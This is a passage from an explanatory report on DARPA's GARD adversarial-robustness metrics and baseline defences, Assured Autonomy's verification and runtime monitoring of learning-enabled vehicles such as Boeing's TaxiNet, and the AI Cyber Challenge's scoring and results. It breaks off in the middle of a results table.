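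The rule for passing was less clear. Scores vary with the test inputs, so DARPA wanted them calculated on many random samples, and wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile of resulting values". Taken literally, this means that only the best tenth of the samples had to reach the target. DARPA may have meant that nine samples in ten had to reach it, a much harder requirement that a defence could fail even if it met the literal one.

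### Why a DIBD of 100 was often impossible

The two measures are closely related. Multiplying and dividing the DIBD by N − P gives:

DIBD = DFOM × (N − P) / (B − P)

The fraction on the right depends only on how well the baseline does. It is 4 if the baseline recovers a quarter of the lost accuracy, and 2 if it recovers half. The DFOM cannot exceed 1 unless the defence makes the model more accurate than it was before the attack, so the fraction is effectively the highest DIBD that any defence can get.

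A DIBD of 100 is therefore possible only if the baseline recovers at most 1% of the lost accuracy. In the example, the attack lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points, so the baseline would have to recover no more than 0.8 points. It recovers 20 points, so even a perfect defence would have a DIBD of 4.

The target also becomes impossible to meet as existing defences improve. For images, a final DIBD above 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the loss. If the baseline in the example reached 40% accuracy instead of 30%, a perfect defence would score 2.7 and fail.

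Dividing each DFOM target by the corresponding DIBD target gives the share of the loss that a baseline defence would have to recover for the two targets to be equally demanding. For images, this share is 23% in Phase 1, 35% in Phase 2 and 32% in Phase 3. For sound and video, it falls from 23% to 7% and then to just under 1%. The Phase 3 sound and video targets are therefore equally demanding only if existing defences would be nearly useless against Phase 3 attacks.

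That was a reasonable guess in 2019. DARPA believed that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system or a defence against one, and most video research applied image methods to one frame at a time. Only a nearly perfect defence could achieve a DIBD above 100, and only if the guess was right.

Two Six Technologies led the development of the Armory testbed, whose documentation has enough measurements to check this. The documentation lists accuracies for ordinary models with and without simple baseline defences. The last two columns below follow from those accuracies, and the DIBD is what a perfect defence would get, with M equal to N.

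| Test | N | P | B | Loss recovered by baseline | DIBD of a perfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images, faint pattern added | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 39% | 2.6 |
| Overhead images, visible patch added | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.21 | Less than none | Negative |
| Satellite images from two sensors, patch on one | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None | Undefined |
| Video, slightest changes to frames | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 88% | 1.1 |
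| Video, larger changes to frames | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 25% | 4 |
| Video, altered border on 15% of the frame | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1% | 92 |

In the first test, a perfect defence would miss the final target of 3 for images. With the smallest changes to video, it would miss even the Phase 1 target of 1.3, because the baseline already recovered most of the loss. With the visible patch, the baseline made performance worse, so B − P is negative and a better defence gets a lower score. For the satellite images, the DIBD cannot be calculated because it requires dividing by zero.

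The video border test comes closest to the conditions DARPA had assumed, but it used only 100 clips, and the baseline gained only one clip. The DIBD is positive only if the baseline gains at least one clip, so no defence can score above 100 on a test of this size. A higher score would require both a larger test and a very bad baseline.

These were reference runs for developers and may not match DARPA's official evaluations. The baselines compressed the image or video, whereas the solicitation had suggested adversarial training. In the overhead image tests, the researchers also prepared the attack against the undefended model. An attacker who had planned for the compression would probably have done more damage, which would lower B and raise the highest possible DIBD. The limits therefore depend on the set-up, which is a problem for a measure that DARPA wanted to use across scenarios. Among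 the video tests alone, the best possible score ranges from 1.1 to 92.

DARPA did not intend to apply the targets mechanically. An evaluator could still use the DFOM, which has none of these problems as long as the attack does some harm.

### How the baseline defences performed

In one Armory test, the attacker placed a patch in a scene to make an object detector report a particular object that was not there. The strongest attack succeeded 99% of the time, with or without compression. Compression is a more plausible defence against faint adversarial patterns, because it discards the fine detail they consist of.

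Compression sometimes made speech recognition less accurate. The software got 10% of words wrong on clean recordings and 27% wrong under one attack. Compressing the audio as an MP3 raised these error rates to 13% and 36%.

Compression did better in a test recorded in Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, where the attacker tried to reverse the meaning of a sentence, for instance by turning "he is a good person" into "he is a bad person". When the added noise was very quiet, compression reduced the share of transcripts that contradicted the speaker from 53% to 34%. When the noise was louder, compression reduced the share only from 98% to 96%.

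GARD's researchers also tested whether adding a depth sensor to a camera helps detectors resist attacks. It seems likely to help, because an attacker who fools a camera may not fool a sensor that measures distance. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* scores detectors from 0 to 1 on how accurately they find and locate objects in simulated street scenes and overhead views. In the street scenes, a patch cut the score of a camera-only detector from 0.79 to 0.38, and the score of a detector with both sensors from 0.90 to 0.50. In the overhead views, the camera-only score fell from 0.65 to 0.05, and the score with both sensors fell from 0.66 to 0.14.

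The second sensor helped, but not nearly enough to make the detector safe. One reason is that the attacker could alter the depth data as well as the picture, as a later version of Armory's *Scenarios* explains. The tests were small, with about 20 images each.

These results all depend on how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of the field, advises simulating attackers who know about the defence and design their attack around it. For example, an attacker who expects the defence to compress images can look for changes that survive compression. The survey describes tests without such attackers as "of very limited utility".

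DARPA ruled out inventing new attacks but allowed the testbed team to adapt published ones to each scenario, and most of the scenarios in Armory's documentation call for adaptive attacks. Without adaptation, the tests could have been misleading, since an old attack may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adjusted it.

The programme also tried to teach researchers to test their own work more thoroughly. When DARPA (2021) released GARD's tools to the public, it noted that researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation broke it. One of the tools was a collection of "test dummies" from Google Research, which are defences with known flaws that researchers practise on by trying to find out why they fail.

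### No published scores for the final targets

The value of M is missing. Armory's published tables cover the baselines but not the defences that GARD's teams invented, and DARPA does not appear to have published a DFOM or DIBD for any of those defences in any phase. The results listed on DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, are Armory, the test dummies, a dataset of photographs containing printed adversarial patches, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an existing library of attacks and defences that the programme expanded.

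The public record does not show whether any team recovered 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack. This also makes later attacks on the same defences hard to interpret. An outsider breaking a defence would suggest a weakness in DARPA's tests if the defence had met its target, but would be unsurprising if it had not.

The officials in charge did not claim that the programme had solved the problem. In a 2023 interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said he did not expect anyone to find "one defense that will be perfect forever", and compared the contest between attackers and defenders to cat and mouse. He hoped developers would share a toolkit, so that when somebody found a better defence, everyone could install it quickly. People protect ordinary software this way, and it is a much more modest goal than making machine learning "incapable of being deceived".

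Draper also said that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go" on the theoretical objective. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key provides, but nobody could say anything similar about a defended neural network. In 2024 DARPA invited proposals for AI Quantified, a programme that addressed a broader version of this problem by seeking mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can do. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy*, the best assessment methods were still "ad hoc" and lacked a rigorous theory.

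### The handover to the Pentagon's AI office

On 27 March 2024, Turek, by then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the conversation as *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that DARPA had given some of the programme's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon had set up the CDAO in 2022 to help the whole department adopt AI.

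Turek said the CDAO could customise the tools for military use and anyone else could download the open-source versions, which IBM and Two Six planned to keep developing. Some of the new algorithms came from work with researchers at Google.

This was the kind of transition DARPA looks for, but it is weak evidence of how well the defences work. A "state-of-the-art" defence is one that does better than the alternatives, and when those recover little or nothing, it can still fail most of the time. Turek did not give any scores or name a military system that used the defences.

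GARD ended as planned and roughly on time. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was finishing.

### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

A year after the handover, DARPA still considered AI models brittle, according to its solicitation for a successor programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). SABER concentrates on models that interpret sensor data rather than those that generate text or pictures.

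In laboratory studies, most researchers had given attackers full access to the model and complete control of its input. On a battlefield, an attacker first has to get hold of the model, and a printed patch has to work in bad weather, in glare and from changing angles. DARPA called it "an open question" whether attacks would be as effective there as in the laboratory, and there was no well-developed way to test military systems already in use.

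SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, a government team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second, it tries to make drones fail their missions. The team starts without passwords or model weights. It can use printed objects, hack into the system that trains the model, or interfere with the sensors.

A low DFOM under white-box attack may understate the robustness of a system whose model is well guarded. GARD also left ordinary cybersecurity out of its scope, so even a high DFOM does not mean a system is protected from an intruder who changes the model's weights directly.

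Adversarial training, which DARPA had hoped to beat by a wide margin, remains a standard choice. HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a guide to protecting image classifiers, calls it the "gold standard". It helps considerably, but some attacks still succeed. In tests reported in *ARMOR++* (2026), a new attack fooled an adversarially trained deepfake detector about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for an older standard attack, even though the researchers had not adapted the new attack to that defence. Testing with only the older attack would therefore have underestimated the detector's vulnerability by a factor of about three.

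## Assured Autonomy: safety arguments for vehicles that learn

GARD tested whether a model gave the right answer, while Assured Autonomy dealt with the whole vehicle, including its sensors, its steering and whatever would take over if the AI failed. The programme had this wider scope because a wrong answer is dangerous only if the vehicle then does something unsafe. For example, a car that misreads one frame of video and corrects itself on the next may never leave its lane.

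### Why the usual safety tests fail

Developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that they must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Darren Cofer led the programme's team at the aerospace company Collins and had worked on the standard. Developers write tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code those tests run. Code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for.

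Checking that tests run all of a program's code is nearly useless for a neural network. A network does much the same arithmetic for every input, so a few tests can run all of its code without revealing how it will behave on the next picture. Engineers also cannot trace its weights back to requirements.

A second problem arises if a vehicle retrains itself after certification, because the safety evidence then applies to an older version of the system. According to DARPA (2017), existing methods assumed that systems "once deployed, do not learn and evolve".

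Developers could instead drive the vehicle until they had enough accident statistics to compare it with human drivers. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, cited an estimate in *Assured Autonomy* (2017) that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it offered little confidence about rare disasters.

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines a learning-enabled component as a part, such as a trained neural network, whose behaviour comes from a learning process. It defines continual assurance as provisionally establishing at the design stage that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitoring and updating that judgement while the system operates.

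The judgement takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument that connects claims about safety to evidence. The claim that an aircraft will stay on the runway might rest on a claim about its brakes, which rests on test results. DARPA wanted assurance cases that a computer could re-evaluate during a mission. If a proof holds only in daylight, for example, a runtime monitor, which is software that watches the system as it operates, could check the light and withdraw the proof from the argument at dusk. Neema called such evidence "conditional".

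### The 2017 targets

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. The first covered design and verification, the second monitoring and safer ways of learning, and the third assurance cases. Teams in the fourth provided vehicles and test problems, and could not also work on the other three. The programme ran from May 2018 to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months.

The solicitation had four goals, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017). They were to verify larger systems, make monitoring cheaper, scale up the assurance cases and reduce the number of trials. Neema's slides for prospective bidders attached numbers to them:

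| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system verified | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 complex ones |
| Monitoring overhead | — | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | — | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

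A dimension is one of the quantities needed to describe the system at a given moment, such as speed or heading. Overhead is the extra computing the monitors require, as a share of what the vehicle normally uses.

These targets were looser than GARD's. Neema labelled the table "illustration purposes" and asked bidders to propose their own measures in line with it.

The last row shows how heavily DARPA wanted to rely on the other kinds of evidence. A thousandth of the original number of trials is 10 to 100. If a vehicle fails each trial with probability *p*, it passes all *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A vehicle that fails 2% of the time would pass 100 trials in a row about 13% of the time. A hundred successes cannot establish that a vehicle is safe, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors.

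### Testing an aircraft that steers by camera

The best-documented demonstration is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the ground. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

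Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested this with VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches for conditions in which a system fails. They let the simulated aircraft start up to 8 metres off the line, so they gave it time to recover:

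◇[0,10] □ (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5 m)

The diamond means "at some point in the first 10 seconds" and the square means "from then on". A computer can check this exact statement against a recording of each run.

The researchers ran more than 4,000 tests of 30 seconds each in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of the tests and left the runway in 9%.

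They then looked for the causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning and where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. To find out whether the controller was also at fault, they reran the failed tests with the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, and the controller passed them all.

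Retraining the network on simulated pictures helped, even with no more pictures than before:

| Version of the network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures of difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still strayed several metres from the line at the intersection, and did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", but noted that Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype. Their method is good at finding faults, but a system could pass such tests and still have some.

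### What researchers proved about taxiing

Katz, Corso and two colleagues at Stanford University did obtain a proof for a taxiing network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Stanford was also part of the Collins team, but NASA and the National Science Foundation funded this work. The network was much smaller than Boeing's and took greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

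A proof has to cover every picture the camera might take, but nobody can define all the pictures that look like a runway. Katz and colleagues trained a second network, called a generator, to produce these pictures from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary details such as the centreline dashes. They then connected the generator to the taxiing network, creating a combined network that takes four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels.

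They divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angle the system could choose, given any picture the generator could draw there. The steering rule was simple:

steering angle = −0.74 × distance from centreline − 0.44 × heading error

The researchers used those angles and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and then which cells could eventually lead off the runway. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway and pointing roughly along it would stay on it. If its heading was less than 10 degrees off, it would be near the centre within 16 seconds and remain there.

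This guarantee covers the aircraft's path, not just the network's outputs, but it applies only to images the generator can produce. The generator was trained on simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Boeing's network had failed because of shadows, dim light and an intersection, so a proof of this kind could leave out the most important causes of failure.

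The method also scales badly. A grid with 128 divisions per dimension has 16,384 cells in two dimensions and about two million in three. With the 20 dimensions DARPA wanted in Phase 1, it would have more than 10⁴². Other methods avoid a full grid, but camera images remain difficult to describe. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there was still no established mathematical model of the range of images a real system might encounter.

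In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed Boeing's full network, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 pictures. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for instance, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time. They then used software to calculate the probability that a series of such errors would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

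The result is a probability that assumes future pictures will resemble the test set, which is a strong assumption for an outdoor camera. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) later split the pictures into bright and dark sets and analysed each separately, because a single average hides the difference between them.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime check that rejected pictures the network was likely to misclassify. About 82% of the pictures passed. The network classified the heading correctly in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all the pictures, and the calculated risk of an accident fell.

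### Runtime monitoring with a fallback controller

Cofer's team assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong and tried to prevent its mistakes from causing harm. As in HACMS, they focused their proofs on a small part of the system that everything else depended on.

The network steers while simpler software estimates the aircraft's position independently. One monitor uses GPS, another finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and a third works from measured acceleration. A selector picks whichever estimate currently has the least uncertainty. A contingency manager then considers where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked, and gives one of three commands:

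- **Normal** leaves the network's steering alone.
- **Slow** shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate.
- **Halt** stops the aircraft.

Slowing down avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the current picture resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when the system resumes normal speed.

The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code was correct. These proofs show that the software responds properly to the estimates it receives, but cannot show that a GPS reading is accurate.

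To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks, including one trained only on morning pictures that had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon pictures that had to taxi it at noon. In the runs Cofer presented, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides do not give the number of runs, or how often the monitors missed a danger or stopped the aircraft needlessly.

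The team also tested its tools on a real aircraft, a small Boeing test plane. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the plane detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its picture, the plane stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA called this "provably enhancing system safety" but gave no measurements.

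Cofer objected that the monitors and the fallback in this design may have to be as complex as the network they protect. Taxiing is an easy case because GPS can check the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. The network also seems less necessary for taxiing, since the preferred monitor already estimates the position without it. Flight is a harder test because the aircraft cannot stop.

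### Avoiding another aircraft in flight

In Phase 2 the Collins and Boeing teams moved on to collision avoidance. Boeing's network receives eight numbers, including the speeds and headings of both aircraft and the distance between them. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained the network by trial and error in a simplified simulator for the equivalent of three years of flying. Its output becomes a list of waypoints for the existing autopilot to follow.

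In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures occurred when the two aircraft started too close together. The researchers assumed that there was only one other aircraft, that it would not react, and that the system had perfect information about that aircraft's position and speed. They demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna Caravan in Washington state in 2021, but concluded that it needed a monitor because of the "relatively high number of failures".

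A network with eight inputs is much easier to analyse than one that takes images as input. Researchers from Collins and Boeing examined an eight-input network with Marabou, a tool that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that Marabou proved the network always turned away when both aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. It also reports that Marabou found the network could fail to turn away when another aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance.

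Both results concern the network's choice at a single moment. Two aircraft may still collide after the network turns away, or something else may prevent a collision if it fails to turn. In the Collins design, a conventional planner produces a backup route, and a runtime monitor predicts where both aircraft will go and chooses between that route and the network's. The team also tried the design with an intentionally defective network and with a moving storm to avoid.

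DARPA wanted to assure systems that keep learning, but in both examples the engineers trained the network beforehand. The monitors handled changes in the surroundings and mistakes in training, which is an advance on testing alone. The demonstrations did not show how to re-certify a network that keeps learning in service.

### On land and under water

HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. The vehicle's neural network sorted points from a laser scanner into ground and everything else so that the vehicle could recognise obstacles. The researchers used their tools to predict situations in which the AI would behave dangerously, confirmed in simulation that it did, and then moved to the real vehicle, which had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. A monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical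 model used in the proofs.

DARPA reported that the laser-scanning software had verified "mathematical correctness properties" and performed significantly better than a baseline, but did not name the properties or give the size of the improvement. A vehicle must correctly sort points into ground and obstacles to avoid a crash, but doing so does not guarantee that it will brake or turn in time.

Northrop Grumman produced the underwater vehicle with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. The vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. Vanderbilt supplied ALC, a set of tools for designing, training and verifying the learned parts. According to DARPA, the vehicle needed only basic guidance instead of the detailed instructions previously required, and it combined several missions into one. DARPA also reported significant savings in time and energy but gave no figures.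 Those savings show that autonomy was useful but don't establish whether the tools made the vehicle safe.

### Results against the targets

DARPA published its progress report in January 2020, after Phase 1. Neema said "important work needs to be done" before anyone could deploy the technology. The report does not compare any result with the 2017 targets.

In May 2022, just after the programme's scheduled end, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) published a summary titled *Assured Autonomy*. It restates the original goal and says what the programme "will prioritize", but reports no results. An undated DARPA-sponsored summary, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a toolbox, a competition for neural-network verification tools, workshops and publications.

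| Phase 3 target | Results in the public accounts |
|---|---|
| Verify 100 dimensions with 4–6 complex learned components | Marabou analysis of one network with eight inputs |
| Monitoring overhead of 10% | Working monitors, but no overhead figure |
| 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence | An assurance case for taxiing, with no count of its evidence |
| A thousandth of the physical trials | No comparison of trials before and after |

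The teams may have given DARPA better numbers privately, since each had to propose its own measures. The public accounts show that the programme produced working monitors and useful ways of finding faults, but not that it could verify systems of the size DARPA had in mind.

HRL's contract was originally worth just under $10 million and due to finish in May 2022. HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* shows that the contract's potential value later rose to $12.6 million and its end date moved to September 2024.

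### The effect on certification

In 2023, *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues) still described neural network controllers as "difficult or impossible to certify" under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria for aircraft. The paper proposed using an assurance case and a runtime monitor to meet the existing criteria. This suggests that the programme's approach was relevant but that the military had not yet adopted a standard way to use it.

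In May 2023, Cofer reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published draft guidance on machine learning in civil aviation for comment, and that an international industry committee was writing a standard called AS6983. Both addressed the gap that DO-178C leaves. AS6983, for example, would require developers to show how a trained model responds to unfamiliar inputs and small disturbances.

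The programme's methods had some influence on this work. Collins and EASA published a joint report in April 2023 on how formal methods could help satisfy the new European objectives, and Cofer's list of suitable tools included Marabou and runtime monitors. But ASTM F3269-17, the industry standard for monitoring complex functions in drones, dates from 2017, before the programme's research began. The programme's designs therefore partly applied an idea that regulators and industry already had. Cofer did not identify any certification rule that had changed because of Assured Autonomy.

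Cofer recommended starting with networks whose failure would have only minor consequences, and with simple networks that take a few well-defined numbers as input. Engineers might be able to certify the simple networks even for the most critical functions, because they can analyse or test the whole range of inputs. Networks that interpret camera images, like TaxiNet, could not yet meet the same standard.

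## The AI Cyber Challenge: assurance pursued through a prize competition

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) used AI to find and repair flaws in conventional software, whereas engineers in Assured Autonomy used conventional software to stop neural networks from causing accidents. DARPA ran the challenge with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) from August 2023 to August 2025, and paid the teams with prizes instead of research contracts.

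The competition dealt with open-source software, which anyone can read, use and change, and which volunteers often maintain. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), such software makes up most of the code running on critical infrastructure in the United States. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) and patches them without human help. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Its targets were simplified programs on what *ATLANTIS* (2025), the AIxCC winners' technical report, calls "a contrived computer architecture". AIxCC used real projects written in C and Java, and teams could use large language models.

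### Rounds, prizes and the AI companies

| Stage | Date | Winners | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business track | March 2024 | Seven companies with the best concept papers | $1 million each |
| Semifinal | August 2024 | Top seven teams | $2 million each |
| Final | August 2025 | Top three teams | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

The prizes totalled $29.5 million. DARPA first planned to support small businesses through a government research-funding scheme, but replaced that plan with the $1 million prizes (DARPA, 2023).

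In the semifinal, DARPA tested about 40 systems on versions of five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite3, in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. The systems found 22 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 15 of those, according to DARPA (2024), and also found one real flaw in SQLite3. To accept a prize and enter the final, a team had to agree to release its system as open-source software afterwards.

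AI companies supplied the language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits ($50,000 per finalist) and gave technical support. Microsoft provided cloud computing credits for the semifinal. In the scored final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

Because DARPA offered prizes for results instead of contracts for research, it did not have to decide in advance which approach deserved funding. Every team took the same test, which the XAI teams never did, and DARPA published the scores, which it does not appear to have done for GARD's defences.

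A competition also discourages cooperation, and AIxCC's rules barred teams from sharing their technical approaches. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven finalists had separately built much the same supporting software, such as tools for tracking what they spent on language models.

In practice, AIxCC combined features of both arrangements. DARPA awarded $21 million of the $29.5 million before the final, including $7 million for papers describing systems that companies had not yet built. The semifinal prizes funded the finalists' work for another year, so the semifinal worked much like a phase gate.

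### How the scoring worked

The final opened on 26 June 2025, after three unscored rehearsals, and the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They had to search a whole project in 16 of the 48 scored challenges and examine a proposed change to the code in the other 32. Each challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds input to the software under test.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four ways to earn points:

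- **A proof of vulnerability**, which is an input that reliably crashes the software, was worth up to 2 points.
- **A patch** was worth up to 6.
- **An assessment** was worth up to 1. The organisers sent out reports of possible flaws, some of them false, and each system had to judge whether they were correct.
- **A bundle** linked a proof, patch or report about the same flaw. Linking a proof to its patch earned half of their combined value, and adding the right report earned 3 more points. An incorrect bundle lost points.

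The value of a proof, patch or assessment fell steadily to half by the deadline. For proofs and patches, DARPA multiplied the points by:

0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

It then multiplied the team's total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, where *r* is the share of its counted submissions that were correct:

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

In a 12-hour challenge, the time multiplier is 0.875 for a proof submitted after 3 hours and 0.75 for a patch submitted after 6 hours.

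| Submissions | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof only | 1.75 |
| Proof and patch | 6.25 |
| Proof, patch and correct bundle | 9.38 |
| The same, plus three wrong patches | 8.79 |
| The same, plus nine wrong patches | 6.41 |

If the system had submitted everything immediately, it would have scored 12. The patch is worth far more than the proof because it saves developers more work.

The accuracy penalty was mild at first. A single wrong patch would have lowered this system's score by only 0.04 points, while a correct patch for another flaw would have added at least 3, so even a patch with a 2% chance of being right would have been worth submitting. A volunteer who had to review such patches would soon stop reading them. DARPA wanted to leave room for experiment but discourage mass guessing, and the penalty does rise steeply once most submissions are wrong.

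DARPA was stricter about what counted as a correct patch. A patch had to pass the project's functional tests and stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that vulnerability. Competitors could not see each other's inputs, so a patch that blocked only one known input would probably fail. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, wrote in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this encouraged teams to fix the root cause.

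### From source code to patch

The winning system, Atlantis, came from Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how Atlantis and the other finalists' systems worked. The study is well informed but not independent, since its contributors include members of three finalist teams and the company that organised the competition.

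Suppose Atlantis receives an image library in which a malformed picture can make the program write outside the memory set aside for it. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Build the software.** Conventional tools compile the code with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it does something unsafe, such as misusing memory.
2. **Prepare inputs.** Atlantis starts with test files collected before the competition. Language models read the harness, work out what kind of input it expects, and write more files or scripts that generate them.
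3. **Search for crashes.** Conventional programs called fuzzers run the library on a huge number of altered files and keep the ones that reach new code. Another conventional tool calculates what an input must contain to take an untried path. If the search stalls, a language model suggests an input that might get past the obstacle.
4. **Investigate suspicious code.** Meanwhile, language models and a conventional code scanner list places that look vulnerable. Language-model agents try to write an input that reaches each place and triggers the flaw. Atlantis passes failed attempts to the fuzzers, which may be able to turn them into a crash.
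5. **Confirm the flaw.** Conventional software reruns the crash, discards duplicates by comparing which functions were running, and submits the proof.
6. **Write a patch.** Language models diagnose the cause. Eight patching agents with different designs are available, and Atlantis stops when one produces a valid patch.
7. **Check the patch.** Conventional tools rebuild the library, rerun the crash and run the project's tests. If a check fails, the agent gets the error and tries again. A language model also judges whether the patch addresses the root cause.
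8. **Submit it.** Atlantis tests the patch against all the relevant crashes it has found, selects a small set of patches that covers them, and submits those. The organisers then test each patch against the other teams' crashes.

Language models mostly make suggestions, and conventional tools check them. This works very well for finding flaws, because a bad suggestion wastes time but does not produce a crash. It works less well for patches, because a patch may suppress the crash without fixing the flaw. In its retrospective, Team Atlanta therefore calls a patch that passes these checks only "likely correct".

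Among the other teams, Theori relied heavily on language-model agents and sometimes submitted patches for flaws it had not proved. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws mainly by fuzzing. Trail of Bits used fixed workflows and cheaper models, and used AI only where conventional tools fell short.

### The results

DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The announcement calls the planted vulnerabilities "63 challenges", and DARPA had originally given their number as 70. The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities and patched 11.

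| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The 68% patched in the final is a share of all the vulnerabilities planted, although DARPA describes it as a share of those found. The systems patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they found in the semifinal and 80% in the final, so most of the improvement in patching came from finding more flaws. The rounds are not strictly comparable because DARPA changed the projects, budgets and rules between them.

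The ranking below uses scores from programme manager Andrew Carney's award presentation (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) and spending figures from Zhang and colleagues. Points for proofs and patches are shown before accuracy penalties.

| Team | Final score | Proofs | Patches | Correct submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
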